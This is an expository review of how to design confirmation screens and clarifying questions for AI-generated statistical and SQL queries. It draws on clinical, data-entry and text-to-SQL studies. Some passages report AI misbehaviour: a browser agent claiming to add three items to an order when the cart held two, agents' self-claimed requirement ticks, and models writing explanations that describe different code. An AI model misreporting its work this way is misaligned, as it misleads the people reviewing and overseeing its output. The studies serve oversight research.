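Re-entry may work because it makes people think about the patient, or just because it slows them down. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that it added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session in the trial. The paper also describes an eight-week project in which emergency staff re-entered the patient's initials and year of birth, and wrong-patient near misses fell by 35%.

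A pause without typing has produced a similar result. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) tested a message in five emergency departments that made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. This figure isn't directly comparable with Adelman's 16% and 40%, because the study did not assign clinicians at random and emergency departments have more of these errors than other wards. The result still suggests that part of the benefit of re-entry comes from the delay.

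The check took 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented, mostly because errors were rare. It prevented one error in about 1,700 orders and took roughly three seconds per order. If 20% of queries were wrong, compared with 0.2% of orders, and the same pause prevented the same share of errors, preventing each error would take less than a minute. The second assumption is optimistic, because a clinician who stops to think knows which patient they meant, while a reviewer may not know whether an AI-generated query is correct.

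#### What the identity check leaves out

The trial tested whether clinicians had the right patient. A clinician with the right patient can still order the wrong dose, which is closer to a data query with the right country but the wrong price basis. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined 21.4 million orders that clinicians at one health system placed in 2018. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. They then re-entered 112,114 for the same patient with a changed detail, such as the dose or frequency, and 11,537 for a different patient. An identity check would not catch errors in the first group, which is almost ten times as large as the second, although some of its changes may reflect a change of mind.

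Requiring clinicians to re-enter every detail would take much longer, and people find ways around checks that slow them down. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a US safety guide that used to recommend that clinicians have only one patient record open at a time, which experts thought would prevent mix-ups. A randomised trial and several other studies then found no reduction in errors, and clinicians reported working around the limit by borrowing colleagues' log-ins or giving orders verbally. The guide has dropped the recommendation.

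Wristband barcodes are more effective, but staff can get around them by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside. Re-entry in a query tool would have a similar weakness if the model's choice stayed on screen, because the user could copy "current prices" without thinking about it.

A check doesn't always need an extra step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders and reports significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The study was observational, so patients with and without photographs may have differed in other ways. The photograph presumably helps because the clinician has met the patient and can recognise the wrong face at once.

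### Entering data twice

People who type up survey forms or laboratory records commonly check their work by comparing the typed values with the paper by eye, or by typing everything a second time and having software flag any differences.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry (typing the data twice), visual checking, or typing the data once with no check. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets. Double entry was significantly more accurate than visual checking. The double-entry software also flagged values outside the permitted range, so the second typing may not account for the whole difference.

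Visual checking is much like approving a list of parameters, except that the students had the correct values on paper beside them. They only had to judge whether two values matched, not whether a value made sense, and visual checking was still the less accurate method. The errors that remain can do a lot of damage without being obvious. Barchard and Pace point out that a single wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero.

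In a visual check, a person must read each value and notice if it is wrong. Double entry only requires them to type the value, and the computer compares it with the first entry. Someone who is bored or trusts the first entry too much will still trigger a warning if their entry differs.

The method fails when both entries contain the same error. If r is the chance that a wrong value comes up again the second time, then

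catch rate = 1 − r

A typist who hits 7 instead of 4 is unlikely to do it twice in the same place, so r is close to zero. But a typist who misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 may well misread it again. Double entry is therefore good at catching slips but poor at catching misunderstandings. The formula also assumes that when the software flags a difference, the person changes the entry that is wrong.

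### When the reviewer does not know the right value

The students could check entries against a data sheet, the clinicians against the patient they had in mind, and the voters against the candidate they had chosen or the slate they held. A data user can check a query against the terms they typed, but has nothing similar for checking anything the AI added, such as "Prices: current".

One group in Everett's second experiment got an incomplete slate, which told them to skip some contests. In that group, 31% noticed the switched votes, compared with 60% of those with a full slate and 18% of those who chose for themselves. The difference between 31% and 18% could be due to chance. Being told to skip a contest is different from never having thought about price basis, but the result is a reason to doubt that a partial list helps as much as a complete one.

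People reviewing data queries probably also look without noticing errors, and they may well do so more often than voters. Most of the Ann Arbor voters missed a change to a choice they had made minutes earlier, including most of those who looked after hearing that the paper was the official record. A data user may never have chosen a price basis. Of the 44 voters who mentioned a change in the exit survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. Someone who is unsure what "current prices" means has more reason than those voters to assume that the model is right, even without automation bias.

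Re-entry would only partly work in a query tool, where the model supplies the first value and the user supplies the second. Here r is the chance that the user independently enters the model's wrong value. If the model has chosen the euro area, a user who types "Germany" will expose the error. A user who types 2015 will also expose a period that wrongly starts in 2016. But if the model has wrongly chosen gross output, the user will probably type "output". The two entries will then match even though both are mistaken, and the match may make the user more confident in the mistake.

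Whether the comparison catches a wrong price basis depends on what the user knows. An economist who wants real growth will enter constant prices and catch the error. But if the user picks one of the two options at random and the model is right 80% of the time, the comparison would flag 10 of the 20 wrong choices in 100 queries, along with 40 of the 80 right ones. The user would then have to settle 50 disagreements without knowing any more about price basis.

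## Choosing what to show the reviewer

A user who would otherwise pick at random between current and constant prices can make an informed choice if the screen explains that growth measured in current prices includes inflation. Designers can display a query in six main ways, and a screen can combine several.

| Display | What speaks for it | How it can hide an error in the German manufacturing query |
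|---|---|---|
| Raw query | Exact and complete | Few readers know that CP_MEUR is Eurostat's code for current prices in millions of euros |
| Plain-language paraphrase | Anyone can read it | "Growth in German manufacturing output" fits both current and constant prices |
| Labelled parameters | Each choice has its own line | "Indicator: Output" looks right to someone who wanted value added |
| Editable filters | The user can correct a choice on the spot | The menus contain no better dataset |
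| Definitions beside labels | They explain unfamiliar terms | The definition of output is correct but doesn't mention value added |
| Preview of the result | It exposes odd values and units | Growth of 40% over ten years looks plausible |

### What each display is good for

The raw query leaves nothing out. Ipeirotis and Zheng argue that users can detect errors only by comparing the SQL with their question, although this adds work and doesn't make the model more accurate. For someone who can't read SQL or a series key, the raw query is mainly useful for forwarding to a colleague who can.

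A short paraphrase has the opposite problem, because it has to omit something. A complete paraphrase would be "quarterly gross output of German manufacturing at current prices, not seasonally adjusted, from the first quarter of 2015 to the last quarter of 2025", which the reader has to separate into its parts to check. A list of labelled parameters already shows those parts separately.

A list also makes errors easier to point out. *Intent Graph* (2026) describes a data analysis tool in which the model can only fill fixed slots, so an analyst can name the mistake, such as a wrong column, whereas with a free-text suggestion the analyst can only ask again. A user who sees "Prices: current" can likewise object to that line without rewriting the question.

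Editable filters suit statistical queries because every coded dimension already has a list of permitted values, which can be shown in a menu. The menus can also leave out combinations for which the dataset has no figures. Reviewers can't use these filters to fix a query that uses the wrong dataset or adds up figures that should be averaged, unless the designer has included controls for those choices too.

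Definitions are meant to expose errors that a familiar label hides. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* recommends that every answer come with the queries, records and definitions behind it. The definition should come from the agency and mention the nearest alternative. For "output", it could read, "Everything factories produce, including the value of materials they bought. To exclude those materials, choose gross value added." Nobody seems to have tested whether such definitions help people catch wrong queries. They also make the screen longer, and voters were less likely to examine a long ballot than a short one.

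A preview can reveal a wrong unit or an absurd value, but it usually doesn't show which filters the query applied. *XNLI* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who selects films within a range of ratings and gets a bar chart of average budgets by genre. The chart contains no ratings, so the user can't tell whether the filter worked.

Feng and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which nine data analysts explored a film database. In one error, the system read the word "high" as part of a title and kept only films with "high" in their names. When the system failed to recognise a column, which usually left a visible gap in the chart, participants could locate the problem in 12 of 17 cases. When it inferred the wrong column, they could locate the problem in 5 of 14. The researchers identified these cases in interviews, so the counts indicate which errors are hard to find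 but are not a catch rate.

### When the description does not match the query

A paraphrase can also be false if a language model writes it separately from the query. For example, the screen may show "constant prices" while the query requests current prices. The reviewer then approves the paraphrase because it matches what they wanted, but the database returns figures in current prices.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models wrote fluent explanations of computer code but described a different algorithm from the one the code used. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the explanations gave the correct running time about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. The training hadn't rewarded explanations for matching the code, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a current query assistant would do this, but the result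 does show that good writing isn't evidence that an explanation is correct.

The remedy is to generate the description from the query itself, using fixed rules. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for SQL with a tool called STEPS. The tool breaks the query into clauses, translates each term by rule (SELECT becomes "Return", for instance), and puts the clauses in the order the database runs them. The reviewer sees a numbered list of plain, slightly stiff instructions.

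A query to an SDMX database is simpler to translate, because it consists mostly of codes in a known order:

1. The software takes the finished request and looks up the label for each code in the dataset's own code list.
2. It adds a line for every dimension, including any that the request leaves open, which it labels "all values".
3. It adds the dataset, the period and any calculation that will follow.
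4. When the user clicks "approve", it sends that same request.

The last step is easy to get wrong. If the assistant calls the model again after the user approves a query, the model may write a different one, which then runs instead.

Another way to keep the two together is to have the model choose the settings and let ordinary software write the query. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) does this for some of the decisions that a model normally leaves implicit in its SQL, such as what a metric means. The model states each decision as a choice of a fixed type, and a program turns the choices into SQL. A screen could display those same choices, so no separate description would be needed.

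Software can also test whether a description and a query match. In *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) count the two as consistent only if every table, column, value, join and calculation in the query appears in the description, and everything in the description appears in the query. A screen would fail this test if it omitted the query's seasonal filter, or if it listed "Prices: constant" when the query had no price filter.

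In their system, after the model has written the SQL, another program looks for values that don't exist in the database and replaces each with the closest stored value, if it is similar enough. This is useful because 22.5% of the questions in their medical dataset contain a value in a different form from the stored one. But a description written before the replacement could show the old value, so the software should build the display after the last change to the query.

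Qiu and colleagues distinguish consistency from faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A confirmation screen doesn't need faithfulness, because a reviewer who sees that the query uses current prices can reject that choice without knowing why the model made it. The screen must be consistent with the query, but the query can still be wrong. For example, a display generated by rule will reproduce "Indicator: Output" exactly, even if the label is misleading.

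### Explanations that users can edit

SQLucid, a successor to STEPS, has produced the most encouraging results for a display generated from the query. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022. One step in the explanation reads "Keep the records where month is January". The model has misread the quarter and dropped the year. The user changes the step to "between January and March" and adds another for 2022, and the software rewrites the affected parts of the query.

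SQLucid also shows the result after each step and highlights the relevant column when the user points at its name. A button reveals the SQL, which pilot study participants who knew SQL had asked for.

Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with two older tools, DIY (Debug-It-Yourself) and MISP. DIY links words in the question to parts of the query, explains the query step by step, and lets users change names and values through drop-down menus. *DIY*, by Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, describes an earlier trial of the tool with 12 users. MISP asks multiple-choice questions. Thirty people from a university, half of whom had never used SQL, used all three tools. They had ten minutes with each tool for eight tasks.

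| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Completed tasks with a correct query | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Tasks in which the first query was already correct | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.42 | 5.29 | 3.79 |

The accuracy figures leave out tasks that participants skipped or didn't reach. Of all eight tasks, participants solved about 70% with SQLucid, 43% with DIY and 20% with MISP, so speed accounted for much of the advantage.

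Since about half of the first queries were correct, participants had to decide whether there was an error at all, as they would on a confirmation screen. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong queries they repaired. If the shares of correct first queries also hold for the completed tasks, and nobody spoiled a correct query, the repair rate with SQLucid was

(85 − 48) / (100 − 48) ≈ 71%

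The same calculation gives 37% for DIY and 10% for MISP. All three figures are probably too high, because people could skip the tasks they found hardest. Still, 71% is a good result for a group where most people knew little or no SQL. Those who had never used it did almost as well as the experts.

#### Why SQLucid found a gain

Ning and colleagues had found no significant benefit from DIY, MISP or a diagram of the query over editing the SQL directly. SQLucid's success is compatible with this finding, because neither its study nor the STEPS study included a group that edited the SQL directly. If DIY and MISP are about as good as direct editing, a tool that beats both might beat direct editing too. But that inference combines experiments with different participants and tasks, and the group that built SQLucid also rebuilt DIY for the comparison.

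The earlier experiment also gave better explanations less chance to help, because participants already knew that every query was wrong.

SQLucid's biggest advantage may have been that users could describe any correction in their own words, while DIY's menus covered only certain parts of the query. In the STEPS study, 11 of the 24 participants complained that the menus limited what they could change. The published results don't show how often people noticed an error but couldn't fix it. On a screen of statistical parameters, a menu is usually enough to change a country or a price basis, so copying SQLucid's free-text editing there might help much less.

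The extra features seem to have added little accuracy. A year earlier, the STEPS study found almost the same figures without highlighting or intermediate results: 86%, against 68% for DIY and 57% for MISP. Tian and colleagues then tested SQLucid on eight more people with these features switched on or off. Participants got 81.6% of completed queries right with the text explanation alone and 84.3% with all the features on. Eight people are too few to draw a conclusion from that difference. The features did help participants complete more tasks, 6.4 instead of 4.9, and made them more confident.

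DIY previewed results on a small sample of the data, and users were confused when these differed from the results on the whole database. SQLucid therefore runs each step on the full data. In a test, SQLucid's first author tried 100 tasks and got 89% right. In one of the failures, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored it as "France". That even someone who knew the tool so well could make this mistake is a good argument for menus that list the stored values.

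The STEPS paper also reports an accuracy of 97.9%, but that is for a simulated user who finds every error and describes every correction perfectly. The figure shows what the repair software can do and does not measure how many errors people notice.

### More confidence without more errors caught

A display can also make people more confident without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research on Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

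In the first study, participants saw the agent's full log of its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed they didn't live in Washington State, although residents pay a different price. These unstated assumptions are much like "Prices: current", and they were easy to miss in a long log.

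The log could also be false. In another task, the agent reported adding three items to a restaurant order, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

#### Three ways to summarise the agent's work

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a written summary with citations linking each statement to a screenshot. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of the task, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

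| Display | Right about wrong outputs | Right about correct outputs | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to only 15, 12 and 9 correct judgements out of 23, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. Each display also had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong outputs, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to catch. Reviewers were slowest with the display that gave the highest accuracy.

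The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to confirm that the agent visited a sensible website and compared the right things, but it can hide a mistake within one of those steps. A query screen that showed the assistant's steps, such as "found the indicator, selected the dataset, checked availability", would have the same weakness, because all three could succeed in a query that used the wrong price basis.

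#### The final design

The third study retested the list of requirements and assumptions, now linked to the full log and screenshots. A new group of 12 people judged four outputs with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the outputs were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77%) with the new interface and 35 (73%) with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface, so the list of requirements and assumptions didn't help them catch more errors. The difference in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, as participants rejected two correct outputs with the old interface and none with the new one.

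When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271. The confidence interval for this effect includes zero, so the saving is uncertain. When they missed an error, their average confidence in their answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. That result is also imprecise, but it was the largest effect on confidence in the study.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They had based the display on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. One participant said the tick made the agent seem "100% confident".

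A confirmation screen should therefore not put ticks next to parameters just because the model rated them as correct. A tick could still be useful where software has checked something, such as whether the dataset has German figures for 2015, but it should be labelled "data available" so that it doesn't suggest the whole line is correct.

Many participants had free access to the browser and did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. They also judged questions that someone else had chosen. Several said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life. That is plausible, because a person planning a family trip knows where they live, while a participant may not know which answer the researchers want.

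### Marking what the model added

The Magentic-UI participants liked seeing the assumptions even though they caught no more errors when they saw them. One participant particularly valued seeing other possible options, and three wanted to edit the assumptions and have the agent act on the changes.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives a definition that helps decide what belongs on such a list. A choice in AI-written code is an implicit assumption if the request didn't state it, the code depends on it, and another choice would also have satisfied the request but made the code behave differently. "Prices: current" meets all three conditions, but seasonal adjustment often fails the third in annual data.

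Wu's tool shows each assumption on a card that the user can edit, along with alternatives. But the model that lists the assumptions leaves some out. When each item had to name the same decision as a reference list, the best combination of open models scored 0.66 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but it had also produced the reference list. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Wu compared the lists with each other but did not test them with users.

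Software can identify most of a statistical query's assumptions without guessing, because the dataset's definition lists every dimension. The software can show all the dimensions and mark the ones the user didn't mention. A few choices aren't dimensions, such as the dataset, its publication date and any calculation, so each of those needs its own fixed line.

Deciding what counts as mentioned is harder. XNLI, the system Feng and colleagues built after their pilot study, links each setting to the words that led to it and distinguishes explicit settings from inferred ones. In a controlled study, it improved accuracy significantly over a system without explanations. But XNLI also had editing controls and suggested better wordings for the question, so the marking may have contributed little.

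The German manufacturing question needs a third category, such as "interpreted". The user typed "Germany" and never mentioned prices, but "output" falls in between because the user typed the word and the model supplied its technical meaning. If the model assigns the categories itself, it may well record "output" as stated, since the label matches the question. It would be safer to count a setting as stated only if software finds its label in the question and no other indicator could go by the same word.

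A mark is better if it names the rejected option, because this shows the reader that there was a choice. For example, "Prices: current, not adjusted for inflation" is better than "Prices: current". *Lexara* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating AI data assistants, scores answers on whether they state their assumptions about filters, time frames and calculations. Its example of a top-scoring answer states that sales means "total revenue, not net".

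If a screen marks everything, the marks stop being useful. *Intent Graph* suggests ranking choices by how much they would change the later analysis. A query tool could run the alternatives in the background and highlight an assumption only if another value would noticeably change the answer. In the earlier example, German factory production grew by 40% in current prices and about 7.7% in constant prices, so price basis would rank first. The tool should probably not show the two growth rates at this point, though, because someone who hopes to report strong growth might choose the price basis that gives the higher figure.

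### Two displays of the German manufacturing query

Suppose again that the user wants seasonally adjusted real growth in gross value added and asks, "How has manufacturing output in Germany grown since 2015?" The model writes a query for gross output at current prices without seasonal adjustment. The first display lists only what the user typed:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Country | Germany |
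| Industry | Manufacturing |
| Indicator | Output |
| Period | Since 2015 |

Every line restates the user's question, so the user has no reason to hesitate. Two of the three errors don't appear, and the word "output" obscures the third.

The second display comes from the finished query and marks where each value came from:

| Setting | Value in the query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Current, not adjusted for inflation | **Added.** Alternative: constant prices, which show real growth |
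| Seasonal adjustment | None | **Added.** Alternative: adjusted, for comparing different quarters |
| Indicator | Gross output, including the value of bought-in materials | **Interpreted** from "output". Alternative: gross value added |
| Period | First quarter of 2015 to last quarter of 2025 | Start from "since 2015", end **added** |
| Frequency | Quarterly | **Added.** Alternative: annual |
| Dataset | National accounts by industry, latest version | **Added** |
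| Country | Germany | From "Germany" |
| Industry | Manufacturing, excluding mining and energy | From "manufacturing" |

All three errors are now visible, each with an explanation and an alternative that the user could select from a menu. The added and interpreted settings come first because people tend to check the words they typed and may stop before they reach the end. The drawback is that if the model had chosen the euro area by mistake, the user would have to read to the seventh line to find out. A heading such as "Germany, manufacturing, 2015 to 2025", also generated from the query, would put the basic facts back at the top.

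No experiment seems to have compared two displays like these. The second makes more errors visible, which raises v in the catch-rate formula, c = v × e × n. It may also raise n, the share of readers who recognise an error, because it explains the terms. But it is twice as long and has far more text, so e, the share of users who read the relevant line, could fall. Suppose the first display shows a third of errors, 60% of users read the relevant line, and half of those recognise the error, which gives a catch rate of 10%. If the second display shows 90% of errors and the other two rates stay the same, the catch rate rises to 27%. The second display would lose this advantage only if the share of users who read the relevant line fell to about 22%.

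These rates are invented. The Magentic-UI result is a reason not to expect too much from a list of assumptions. The second display also takes longer to read, even when the query is right. A user who only wants a rough idea of German manufacturing may prefer to see just the price basis and the indicator, with the other lines hidden until they ask for them.

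## Deciding when to ask and in what form

The designer can ask the user to approve a finished query, choose among several, or clarify a single unclear term. A user who doesn't want to read eight settings about German manufacturing might still answer one question about prices.

| Form | What the user sees | How the user would correct a wrong price basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | "Prices: current. Run this query?" | Notice the line and object to it | One click accepts everything |
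| Choose among alternatives | One version in current prices, another in constant prices | Compare the versions | The number of versions multiplies |
| Answer a question about one term | "Should growth include price rises?" | Answer the question | The system must first detect that something is unclear |

Approval is quickest when the query is right, but the user has to find any error unprompted. With the other two forms, the user states what they want without having to suspect a mistake. The hospital trial gives some support to these forms, because re-entering a patient's details prevented more errors than a confirming click, although the clinicians there knew the right answer.

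Users who don't know which option is right may do worse when asked to choose than when asked to approve the model's choice. Suppose the model picks the right price basis for 80% of such users. If they approve whatever it picked, 20% get the wrong figure. If they choose at random between two options, 50% do. Asking users to choose improves the results only if they are right more often than the model.

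Questions about an unclear country nearly always pass that test, because users know which country they mean. Whether a question about price basis passes depends largely on its wording. More people can say whether they want growth with inflation removed than can choose between "current" and "constant" prices. An option such as "Not sure, use the recommended setting" lets users who can't answer leave the decision to the system.

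### Complete alternatives or separate questions

Offering a choice of complete queries works when one term is unclear but quickly becomes impractical when several are. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, one of which asks for each nation's total revenue in 1995. Revenue can be before or after discounts and can include or exclude returned items. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year can apply to any of four dates, such as the order date. These choices produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 complete queries, but asking about each choice separately takes only four questions, with ten options in total.

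Hu and colleagues compared the approaches using o4-mini, a 2025 model, with another language model playing the user:

| How the system resolved the ambiguity | Correct final queries | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 43.7% | 34 |
| A list of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Multiple-choice questions and sliders, one for each unclear point | 42.4% | 18 |

Separate questions did about as well as conversation with roughly half the effort. Limiting the conversation to one question reduced its effort score to 20 but also reduced its accuracy to 31.5%.

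The effort score counts the text the simulated user wrote, plus a tenth of the text it read. A click adds almost nothing to the score, even if a real person would need a minute to decide what to click. The simulated user also always knew the intended answer, so the test can't measure what happens when people are unsure.

### How a system finds the unclear term

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AMBISQL*, describe a system that looks for ambiguity before writing any SQL. It works in five steps:

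1. A language model reads the question and the structure of the database. Its instructions define seven types of ambiguity, with examples, and it marks each phrase that fits one of them.
2. The system writes a multiple-choice question about each phrase, with options from the database where possible.
3. The user picks an option, types a different answer under "Others", or skips the question by choosing "Abstain". They can also add conditions of their own.
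4. The system updates the request and checks it again, because an answer or an added condition can be ambiguous too.
5. When the system finds no more ambiguities, it passes the clarified request to the program that writes the SQL.

Three of the seven types concern the database. A word may fit several columns or tables, a word may not match any stored value, or the operation the user wants may be unclear, such as whether to sort or group by date. The other four concern knowledge and reasoning outside the database. The question may not specify the source of a fact, may lack context (an exchange rate without the currencies), may rest on a false premise, or may be vague about place or time. In one example, a user asks about racing drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War, and the system offers 30 April 1975 and 29 March 1973 as possible end dates.

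In the German manufacturing question, "output" fits the first type and "since 2015" fits the last. Price basis is harder to classify because Ding and colleagues define an ambiguity as a phrase in the user's question, and this question has no phrase about prices. The model could flag "grown" as ambiguous, but only if it had already identified inflation as an issue.

For unstated settings like this one, going through the dataset's own list of dimensions is more dependable. A language model is still useful for ambiguous words such as "output".

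#### Missed ambiguities and unnecessary questions

Ding and colleagues supply 40 sample questions for demonstrations but report no detection rate or user study. The ARCS benchmark provides some evidence on how well models detect ambiguity. It has 311 tasks based on 101 questions about six existing databases, and the researchers spent about two and a half hours annotating each question.

| | GPT-5 | GPT 6 Sol |
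|---|---|---|
| Found every ambiguity and all its meanings | 59% | 41% |
| Found exactly those and nothing else | 0% | 9% |
| Wrote a correct query when given all the answers | 68% | 75% |
| Wrote a correct query after finding the ambiguities itself | 58% | 52% |

GPT-5 found more of the ambiguities than the newer GPT 6 Sol, but it always added something that the annotators had not listed, so it would have asked unnecessary questions. GPT 6 Sol was better at writing SQL but ended up with fewer correct queries. In this test, asking too few questions did more harm than asking too many. The result might be reversed with real users because, unlike a simulated user, they get tired of questions.

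Some of the unnecessary questions came from treating a clear phrase as ambiguous, or from offering the same period twice in different words. Hu and colleagues examined three models by type of ambiguity, and all three were poor at noticing when a calculation was unclear. This matters for statistical queries because a list of filters may not show the calculation either.

### Choosing the question that settles the most

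A system that finds several unclear points has to decide which to ask about first. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty. A language model writes several candidate queries and gives each a probability. The software treats each difference between the queries, such as which column to use, as a possible question.

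Entropy measures the uncertainty, in bits. If the candidate queries y have probabilities P(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Entropy is zero when only one candidate remains and highest when all are equally likely. If a question X has possible answers x, its expected information gain is

IG(X) = H(Y) − Σ P(x) H(Y | X = x)

The last term is the average uncertainty left after the user answers. Suppose the model proposes three queries for German manufacturing:

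| Indicator | Price basis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gross output | Current | 0.5 |
| Gross output | Constant | 0.3 |
| Gross value added | Constant | 0.2 |

The entropy is about 1.49 bits. If the system asks about price basis, there is a 50% chance that the user will say "current", which leaves one query and no uncertainty. If the user says "constant", two queries remain with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their entropy is 0.97 bits. The expected gain is

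1.49 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 1.00 bit

Asking about the indicator would gain only 0.72 bits, because the model already gives gross output a probability of 80%. The first question is therefore about price basis. Once the user answers, the system removes the queries that don't fit, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats the process until one query is likely enough or the remaining queries no longer differ.

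Qiu, Li and colleagues tested this on 290 questions for which the model gave no candidate a probability of 0.7 or more. The final query returned the right result for 76.6% of them, compared with 70.1% when the system chose at random what to ask users. The published breakdown by difficulty implies 67.5% for random choice, so the gain may be larger. Simulated users answered the system's questions. Almost a quarter of the system's results were still wrong, perhaps because none of the original candidates was right.

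#### What information gain leaves out

The calculation depends on the model's own probability estimates. If the model assigned a 95% probability to current prices, a question about price basis would gain only 0.29 bits of information. If all its candidates used unadjusted data, a question about seasonal adjustment would gain nothing, and the system would never ask it. If the model is confident in a wrong interpretation, the error therefore reaches the user without a question.

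The formula also doesn't account for how much a difference matters. In a worked example by Qiu, Li and colleagues, a user wants a list of employees who joined the sales department after 2020. By the formula, asking which columns to display gains 0.97 bits, while asking whether to include marketing staff gains 0.72. Yet the marketing question would change who is on the list, while the column question would change only what the list shows about them.

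*PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) partly solves this by grouping queries that return similar results. The system uses GPT-4o to generate 50 candidate queries, runs them on a test database and groups them by result. It then finds the pieces of SQL that are unusually common in each group and asks the user whether to include the one with the highest information gain. In automatic tests, this method settled the meaning in fewer questions than using information gain without the grouping.

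A statistical query tool could go further and weigh each question by how much the user's reply could change the answer. It would then ask about price basis even if the model were fairly sure of its choice, because a wrong choice could change the answer substantially.

### What people did with these questions

Twelve computer science students and professionals, all with some knowledge of SQL, tried PleaSQLarify on five ambiguous questions about films. For each question, they described the result they expected, examined the candidate queries, and narrowed them down to one that matched their description. They completed 84.4% of the 180 parts of these tasks, with partial solutions counted as complete. Eight took part in person and four remotely, and all could ask the researchers questions while they worked.

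The system helped people notice ambiguity. Four of the 12 participants volunteered that they had not seen the ambiguity until the alternatives appeared. One realised only then that films "lasting 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or at least two hours. Five participants found a query they liked better than the one they had originally wanted.

However, seven of the 12 failed at least once to find their original reading. When the researchers encouraged them to consider alternatives, they settled on another that satisfied them. That may be harmless for a list of films, but a user who wants real growth and settles for nominal growth has the wrong figure. The 50 candidates were fixed at the start, so an option missing from them couldn't appear later. A user who has to pick from a list, as in StatGPT's example about Japan's debt, may also pick something that answers a different question.

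Chan and colleagues didn't have participants do the same tasks with another system, so the study doesn't show whether the questions made people more accurate. Most users of official statistics couldn't answer the questions, which were pieces of SQL with "Yes" and "No" buttons.

In the ARCS study, eight people who regularly analyse data asked three questions using a conversational system and three using a multiple-choice system, then rated both systems from 1 to 7. On average, they reported less effort with the multiple-choice system (2.63 against 3.50) and less frustration (2.00 against 2.88). They also found it clearer how that system had interpreted them (5.75 against 5.13).

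Participants' confidence in the results was almost the same, at 5.25 for the conversation and 5.38 for multiple choice. Hu and colleagues did not report how many answers were correct, so it is unclear whether that confidence was justified in either case. The multiple-choice system also showed previews of the results, which participants found useful, so the form of the questions may not explain all the difference in ratings.

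### How often to interrupt

Chan and colleagues cite a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked human SQL experts to write queries, and 31.9% of these included a request that needed clarification. This suggests that a good query assistant would ask questions regularly, but not about every setting of every query.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) schedule checks to minimise the user's time. They first watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking travel. Participants usually looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find any error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step could take as long as doing the task by hand.

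Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(steps i + 1 to j are all right) × T(j) + Σ P(first error is at step m) × [diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + T(m − 1)]

Here T(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. If the check finds nothing wrong, the agent continues. If it finds an error, the user looks through the steps since the last check, corrects the first mistake, and waits for the agent to redo that step and everything after it. The software works backwards from the final step to find the best times to check.

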